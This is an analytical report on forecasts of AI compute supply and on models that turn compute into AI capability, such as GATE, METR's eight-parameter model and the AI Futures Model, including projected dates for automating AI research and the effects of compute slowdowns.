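Dean's forecast did well, though predicting the end of 2025 from April was not very hard, since manufacturers had already planned most of the production. The 2026 figures will be a better test, and will probably exceed the forecast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the stock grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If it grows that much over the whole of 2026, it will reach 52 million, rather than the 40 million Dean forecast. His main error seems to have been underestimating spending, which is running about a year ahead of his forecast.

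### When an exponential meets the limit

A company can increase its compute faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that together use 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. After t years their share is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

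| Years from now | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 6 | 112% |

At these growth rates, the two developers would have all of the world's compute after about five and a half years. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock, so it would at most triple each year instead of quadrupling. A ten-year extrapolation of their past growth would give them three and a half times as much compute as would exist. If the world's stock only doubled each year, they would hit the limit in just over two years.

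World production could speed up to meet their demand, but Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Progress would continue even at the limit, since companies could keep adding chips at a constant rate and the chips would keep improving.

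Each GPT model used to take about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said that a 10²⁷ run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called it unrealistic to expand capacity tenfold every year, which a hundredfold increase every two years would require. Scarce chips were only part of the reason, as researchers had also found ways to get more performance from the same compute.

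### Why lead times might slow growth

Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow well before companies run out of chips or money. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they will probably pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. Each round lasts as long as the hardware takes to build, and larger projects take longer.

| What a company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
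|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarises this as about one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI had somewhat more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

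The direction of the effect is convincing, but the estimate of a five-year delay depends heavily on its assumptions. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would only move the date to about 2032. Epoch AI gets to 2035 by letting the delays accumulate from round to round. It also says that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per step, although its headline figure is a year.

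Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government determined to win could pay for several steps at once. Epoch AI grants all this but doubts it would be enough to prevent a slowdown.

There is little sign of the slowdown so far. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but that year included the rush after ChatGPT, and any further slowing since then is not statistically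 significant. This doesn't refute the argument, because the longest delays apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which individual companies have barely begun to make.

Even without a slowdown, long lead times would limit a company's total compute before they limit its training runs. Epoch AI points out that a company can keep increasing training compute for a year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips.

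### How quickly the projections diverge

Long lead times make the supply of compute easier to predict in the near term. If a new chip factory takes four or five years to build, the factories that will supply chips in 2028 mostly exist or are under construction, and a forecaster can count them. To project supply in 2035, she has to guess what investors will decide to build in 2030.

The table below starts from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and applies three growth rates. The first is the average since 2022, 3.3 times a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The second is Li's figure for the most recent year. The third is Dean's, which falls after 2027 to about 1.7 times a year (1.25 × 1.35).

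| Growth per year | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 220 million | 7.8 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 2.6 times | 135 million | 2.4 billion | 280 billion |
| 2.25 times to 2027, then 1.7 | 100 million | 490 million | 6.7 billion |

The highest projection is about twice the lowest for 2027, 16 times the lowest for 2030 and 460 times the lowest for 2035.

Power and money rule out some of these numbers. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draw about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, not including the power used by the rest of the server and the building. If energy efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate Heffernan quotes for leading AI supercomputers, the compute in the top row would need about 1,270 gigawatts in 2030. That is nearly as much as the 1,350 gigawatts Dean projects for all US power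 plants in 2027. By 2035 it would need 85 times that capacity.

The middle row is plausible for longer. With speed per dollar rising 49% a year, it requires spending to grow about 70% a year, which matches the recent growth in spending by the large cloud companies. But at that rate, $1 trillion in 2026 would become more than $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of current annual world output, and by 2035 it would be about equal to all of that output. Spending growth therefore has to slow within the decade unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, and nobody has good data on when it will slow.

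The supply of compute can be projected reasonably well for two or three years. Projections for 2030 depend mostly on assumptions about how much investors will be willing to spend, and the plausible range for 2035 covers several orders of magnitude.

### What the data leave out

Even the present stock of compute is uncertain. Epoch AI infers chip numbers largely from financial reports and company disclosures. It estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Its chip sales data also rely on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can be lower.

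The growth rate also depends on what forecasters count. Li's figure of 2.6 times is for arithmetic operations. Over the same year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, because the newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next generation of chips will bring a smaller improvement. The difference between the two rates matters if AI systems do much of the research, because a forecast in FLOP may then understate how many of them companies can run.

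Estimates for individual models are even weaker. Companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore a rare check on outside estimates. IT之家 reports that he said outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs for training, and that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier.

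Dean projected that the leading company would finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026 and start one of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP two months later. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with at most one-fortieth of the first run's compute. The comparison is imperfect because Dean modeled the leading company on OpenAI, not Anthropic. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he doesn't know their figures. Dean called his split of compute between training and other uses a best guess. Still, although his projection of how many chips companies would have was close, he was apparently far off on how they would use them.

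A shortage of chips can't explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A million of them running at 30% of their rated speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Chip supply limits the size of a training run, but Anthropic was far below that limit.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also says compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning.

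Kaplan's figures also show how much capability can change after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan objects to limits based only on pretraining loss partly because they could stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. They might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

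These disclosures suggest that trends built on public estimates may be too steep. If outsiders had overestimated every model by the same factor, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be right. It seems likely, though, that they overestimated recent models more, given how little companies have published since early 2025, and that would make the slope too steep.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that outsiders think training compute grew five times a year for three years, or 125-fold in total. If their compute estimate was right for the first model but ten times too high for the last, actual growth was 12.5-fold, or about 2.3 times a year.

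The error carries over to algorithmic progress if forecasters calculate it as the growth that compute doesn't explain. If they infer from capability scores that effective compute grew 15-fold a year, they would credit algorithms with 15 / 5 = 3-fold growth a year, when the true figure was 15 / 2.3 ≈ 6.5-fold. This would barely affect a forecast of next year's scores, since the product is 15 either way. But if an official froze training compute and expected effective compute to keep growing threefold a year, effective compute could grow more than sixfold.

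### Policies already in the baseline

Each of these projections assumes certain policies. Dean assumes that TSMC can keep supplying American companies, and that the United States enforces its export controls on China poorly enough for smuggling to continue. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the baseline depends heavily on trade with the countries that make chips, memory and factory equipment.

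Compute projections also depend on assumptions about permits. US environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle in what it calls the current political climate. Dean projects that AI data centres in the United States will draw about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which assumes that regulators let companies build and connect the power plants. The illustration in which two developers come to hold over 80% of the world's compute also assumes that no competition authority objects.

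Some rules already apply to training compute itself. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for safety obligations, which could give developers a reason to stay below it. There is no evidence that Anthropic stayed below it for this reason, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover more of its own models.

Modellers who add an intervention need to know which policies the baseline already contains. If they take Dean's projection and subtract the full effect of export controls, they count the existing controls twice. They should compare strict enforcement with the weak enforcement he assumed. Faster permits would also be an intervention and would raise the supply of compute above the baseline.

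## How do long-range models turn compute into capability?

An official who knows how much compute developers will have in 2030 still has to estimate what their AI will be able to do with it. Extrapolating the trend in time horizons can't show the effect of a compute cap, because the date is its only input. Estimating that effect requires a structural model, which is a set of equations for the supposed causes of progress. Lowering compute in such a model lowers the projected capability by an amount that depends on the equations.

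Epoch AI built GATE, a structural model of the world economy. The AI Futures Project built a structural model of research inside a leading AI company, and METR has published a much smaller version of it.

### The feedback loop

All three models contain the same loop. Chips supply compute, research improves algorithms, and the two together raise effective compute. Higher effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does part of the research, so algorithms improve faster.

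Modellers need an equation and some numbers for each step, and they have good data for only a few of them.

| Step | Source of the equation | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending to compute | Arithmetic | Data for recent years, judgement for later ones |
| Research to better algorithms | Economic theory | Rough data on past gains, judgement on how fast ideas get harder to find |
| Effective compute to capability | A trend fitted to data | Data for the slope so far, judgement for the level that counts as a milestone |
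| Capability to faster research | Theory about bottlenecks | Judgement, plus staff surveys and a few experiments |

The research equation comes from economists who study growth. They assume that research effort drives progress, but that each further improvement takes more effort than the last:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here S is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research output, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant research output keeps efficiency growing at a constant rate. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research output can sustain. If β is 0.65 and efficiency grows fivefold a year, research output has to grow by a factor of 5^0.65 ≈ 2.8 each year to sustain that rate.

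*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has required more resources than the one before. This makes runaway progress less likely but doesn't rule it out, since AI could add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

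How much effort AI adds depends on the work it can't do. If AI does a share f of the tasks in almost no time, and people do the rest, the speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run only partly in parallel. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100, so the last few per cent add more speed than all the automation before them.

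The data on this step are poor. METR published an experiment in February 2026 in which AI sped up programmers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped them up by a factor of 4 on average, which may well be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal research grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated benchmarks implied. A modeller who calibrates automation to benchmarks may therefore project too much of it.

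### GATE and the decision to invest

Most modellers guess how much investors will spend on compute. In *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), Epoch AI instead tried to derive that spending from the benefits of AI.

GATE has three parts. In the first, on AI development, investment pays for chips, factories, data centres, and research on hardware and software. This produces a stock of effective compute, which society divides between training AI and running it. In the second, on automation, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do them. The third is a standard model of economic growth, in which AI, people and ordinary capital produce output. Society consumes some of this output and reinvests the rest, including in AI.

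GATE therefore has a second feedback loop, in which automation makes the economy larger and a larger economy can afford more compute. The extra cost of expanding capacity quickly holds this loop back, as do bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't yet do. Users can add a further limit by including a fixed resource, such as land. They can also choose whether the people whose work AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good.

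Epoch AI based its estimate of the compute required for full automation on earlier work that compared AI with the human brain. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give 2034 as the year when AI will be able to do people's work.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary "social planner" makes all the investment decisions, rather than companies competing for profit. The planner aims to maximise the value of people's consumption, now and in future. Its best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in AI right away, a result that Epoch AI's own staff doubt. That sum is about a quarter of the world's annual output and at least 25 times what companies are spending on AI data centres in 2026.

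The figure is easier to understand given that the planner in the standard version has perfect foresight. It knows exactly how much compute it will take to automate the economy and how large the reward will be. Real investors know neither. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, while a company that pays for research receives only some of them. Epoch AI provides an optional setting for each problem. One makes the planner uncertain about how much automation a given amount of compute will produce and lets it learn from results. The other makes it ignore part of the benefits of research. *GATE* suggests that uncertainty would lead to more moderate investment and automation.

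The planner's path in GATE shows what investment would be best if the model's assumptions were true, and actual investment could stay far below it. An official who used that path as a baseline, comparing a compute cap with a $25 trillion investment, would greatly overstate the cap's cost. GATE is more useful for testing which assumptions matter, for example by comparing runs with high and low costs of rapid expansion.

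Epoch AI also left several things out of GATE for simplicity. The model doesn't limit training data, it reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, and its list of tasks is fixed, so automation never creates new kinds of work. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. Some of these omissions make growth too fast and others make it too slow, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

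### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR took the opposite approach in February 2026 and left out nearly everything. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a model with eight parameters, which took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It uses the research equation above and adds two more:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))

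In the equation for research output, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. Following Amdahl's law, the equation divides L by 1 − f, the share of tasks that AI can't do, because people work only on those tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute.

The other equation gives the automated share f. C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half of all research tasks. σ is an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0 to 1, and v sets its steepness. The curve never reaches 1, so people always have some work left.

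Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, which he took from other models and from asking around.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Research tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Extra effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% of tasks | 4.5 to 67 times |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.3–1 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 12–35% |
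| Compute growth | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slowing |
| Research staff | Doubling each year until 2029, then growing 10% a year |

The middle of these ranges gives a rough date. If AI starts with 37.5% of the tasks, it needs about two million times as much effective compute to reach 99%. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first (5 × 2.6), and at that rate AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in about September 2031. With the steepest automation curve in the range it would take three years, and with the flattest more than eight.

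In the full model, the growth rate can change. Compute growth slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find, while automation adds research effort. METR gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, research output in the model is 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start.

The dates depend most on v and β. Even with β at 0.9, AI reaches 99% automation in 2034. Dates after 2036 require both slow automation and a high β. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

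That conclusion seems too strong. Several of his assumptions are deliberately cautious, since AI in his model never automates everything and never gets a faster-than-exponential boost. But the ranges for v and β come largely from the judgement of people who work on similar models, and if those people share an error, varying the inputs within their ranges won't reveal it. Kwa also can't test the model on earlier data, because automation is the main effect he is modelling and AI automated very little research before 2025.

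He also finds that labour's share of the returns barely affects the date, because labour and compute both grow quickly in his model. An official studying a compute cap can't rely on this result, since labour's share would matter a great deal if compute were frozen while automated labour kept growing.

### A forecast from three numbers

The AI Futures Project has an even simpler method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called this method the best simple way to predict the Automated Coder.

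An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part AI contributes is uplift − 1. The method assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

time to milestone = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

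Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Milestone at 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift assumed at the milestone affects the forecast date least. Nobody has seen an Automated Coder, so its uplift is a guess, but raising it from 20 to 32, the figure the AI Futures Project's full model gives in the median case, delays the date by less than four months. Today's uplift should be measurable, yet moving from the top of METR's experimental range to Anthropic's survey average brings the date forward by about 20 months.

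The result is directly proportional to the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model that staff were using by then, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The surveys still give the correct doubling time if employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, but the true doubling time is longer if they exaggerate more as AI gets more impressive. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had a subjective sense that AI's contribution was growing more slowly.

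METR's equations help to explain why AI's contribution might double regularly. If uplift equals 1 / (1 − f), and f follows the S-shaped curve, then

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

When effective compute grows exponentially, uplift − 1 does too. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, Kwa's range for v implies that uplift − 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about 9. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end of that range.

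Kokotajlo's result is 2028 and METR's is 2032 partly because their milestones differ. Kokotajlo's is an uplift of 20, which corresponds to 95% automation, while METR's is 99% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 100. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 100 would arrive in May 2029, a year after his milestone. Most of the remaining three years comes from the difference in doubling time. The comparison is rough, since Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding and Kwa's f covers all AI research.

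### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its full model in December 2025. Kwa counts 33 parameters in the model, and the project based only some of them on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The project gives each uncertain parameter a range. In each of many runs, the model draws a value from every range and calculates the resulting course of AI development. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does.

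The model begins with the automation of coding. As AI takes over more coding tasks, engineers set up experiments faster and algorithms improve faster. This stage ends with the Automated Coder. The gain from automating code is limited because a company also needs compute to run the experiments. Labour and compute can only partly replace each other in this model, so unlimited compute would not produce unlimited progress, as it would in Kwa's model.

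In the next stage, AI acquires what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select good experiments and learn from the results. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same experimental compute. When AI matches the best human researcher in taste, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.

Once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating because better AI has better research taste, which helps it build still better AI. But each improvement also takes more research than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without more compute. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more chips. In some of the project's runs, AI goes from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months, while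 in others the acceleration fades.

In August 2026 the project changed the forecasting model so that better algorithms have no effect until the company has trained a new AI model with them. This made very fast takeoffs less likely and made the forecasting model better suited to studying limits on compute.

The three forecasters adjust the model's dates when making their own forecasts. Lifland moves his later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone) was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

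Lifland and colleagues give wide ranges even after these adjustments. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

### Does the time horizon grow faster than exponentially?

The model behind *AI 2027* and the first version of the AI Futures Model both used METR's time horizon to forecast the date of full coding automation. The forecasters chose a horizon they considered long enough for full automation and calculated when AI would reach it. The result depended heavily on the assumed shape of the horizon's growth curve.

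The *AI 2027* model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9 D, then 0.81 D, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

D + 0.9 D + 0.81 D + … = 10 D

If D is four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Suppose (with invented figures) that the horizon is one hour today and an AI coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

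| Horizon today | Months to reach 167 hours, exponential | Months, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 22 |
| 3.5 seconds | 70 | 34 |

The second row starts with a horizon about a thousand times shorter, which delays the milestone by 40 months on the exponential curve but by only 12 months on the faster curve.

On such a curve, the arrival date depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage and very little on how capable AI is now. The blogger titotal made this one of the main points of a long critique of the *AI 2027* model in June 2025. titotal argued that *AI 2027* had neither a good theoretical reason for this curve nor data to support it, and found that a graph its forecasters had circulated didn't match their model.

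The authors accepted some of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. Their main argument is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. They also pointed to the shorter doubling time of about four months in 2024 and 2025, and to the help that AI would give researchers before it could replace them.

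Their main argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends or how sharply. The horizon could keep doubling every four months for another five years before its growth speeds up. The faster growth since 2024 is consistent with either a doubling time that keeps shrinking or a single switch from one exponential to a faster one. When METR fitted curves to its data for 2019 to 2025, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date fitted much worse than an exponential.

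The project's December 2025 model kept faster-than-exponential growth but related it to effective compute and let users switch it off. METR found that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier could still move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter precisely.

By August 2026 the project largely agreed. Lifland and colleagues listed two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far growth exceeds an exponential. They kept the time horizon as one of three ways to set the milestone, but gave the most weight to coding uplift.

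The third method uses revenue. Lifland and colleagues observed that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase on the ECI. They extended this trend to a guess at what a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods share the same projection of effective compute, and he supplied the guesses for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

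Coding uplift can still grow faster than exponentially. In METR's model, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for this share levels off at 105% by default, so it reaches 100% at a finite level of capability, and uplift speeds up on the way there. If the two curves otherwise have the same shape, the AI Futures curve reaches 100% where METR's would be at 95%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the project considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. The choice matters less than it did for time horizons, because uplift − 1 still grows almost exponentially until AI is close to the milestone.

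### How the dates moved

The model behind *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. The December 2025 model moved the date of full coding automation about three to five years later, mainly because the project changed how it modelled the automation of research. The project now expected AI to speed up research less before full coding automation. New data had little effect on the change. The dates then moved earlier three times in a year.

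| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

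The April change followed METR's shorter doubling time for the time horizon. In August the project added uplift and revenue and regraded *AI 2027*, which made a small difference. The November change was much larger, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to 1.9 times its earlier pace. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI's share amounts to a factor of about 1.7, which matches the factor Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

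Speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 requires making researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on research labour, α, is about 0.21, so labour would have to grow twelvefold to raise research output by a factor of 1.7 (12^0.21 ≈ 1.7). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The close match is partly luck, because these are informal self-reports and Kwa's exponent is a guess. But it shows that individual researchers could become far more productive while overall progress speeds up much less.

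If METR is right, the December model misjudged how much AI speeds up research before it can replace the researchers, which the project had already revised. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's parameters and equations but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They also made several simple extrapolations for the Superhuman AI Researcher rather than relying on the model alone.

| Method | Median date |
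|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's effect on their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

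The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes a deliberately naive calculation that implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The methods in the table mostly agree, but they rely heavily on recent evidence from one company. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain about it. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, that error will make several of the dates too early. Zvi agrees that timelines should get shorter, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

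In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings at first but has since grown less comfortable doing so. He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is not evidence of how quickly a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People who expect that to take a long time usually think AI will lack data from areas outside AI research, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. This is a good objection to the 35 to 65% estimate, but it doesn't affect the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

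His other objection does affect that date. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks experimental compute is a likely cause. If Anthropic's researchers made faster progress partly because they could run more experiments, AI contributed less than the factor of 1.7 implies. The feedback from AI to research would then be weaker than in the runs the AI Futures Project kept, and Anthropic's progress would depend more on a continuing supply of chips.

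## What would slower compute growth do to capability?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach a given time horizon if compute grew more slowly. Its model assumes that compute is the only thing that limits research. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

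### The two equations

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | METR's 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| C | Training compute, in FLOP |
| E | Experimental compute, in FLOP |
| A | Efficiency of algorithms, as a multiplier on training compute |
| F | Whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon |
| t | Time, in years |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find |
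| λ | How strongly research output rises with experimental compute |

A × C is effective compute, so in the first equation the time horizon is a function of effective compute. F can be any smooth function at this stage.

The second equation describes algorithmic progress (∝ means "is proportional to"). Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

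This is the research equation from METR's model with research output equal to E^λ, so human researchers and automation play no part.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation uses logarithmic growth rates, which add when quantities multiply. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of the other two. Halving a logarithmic rate makes each doubling take twice as long, so fourfold growth a year becomes twofold.

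The time horizon then grows at this rate:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The next step is to replace the growth of A with something that depends on compute. Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms are improving slowly, E^λ grows faster than A^β, so algorithmic progress speeds up. If they are improving quickly, A^β grows faster and progress slows down. The rate settles where the two grow equally fast:

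growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap from this rate closes within months because compute is growing so quickly, and they ignore this adjustment.

They also assume that developers split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as the total, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of research compute

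This is a proportionality only if γ is constant, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from past growth. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. If both rates were constant, the multiplier between them must have been constant too. A constant γ makes F a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ, and they assume that F will remain one after 2025.

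The claim that slower compute growth would slow horizon growth therefore comes from the equations. In the data, compute and horizons rise together, and other assumptions about research also fit that history.

Suppose the horizon is 10 hours when compute growth halves. A working month, about 167 hours, is then roughly four doublings away.

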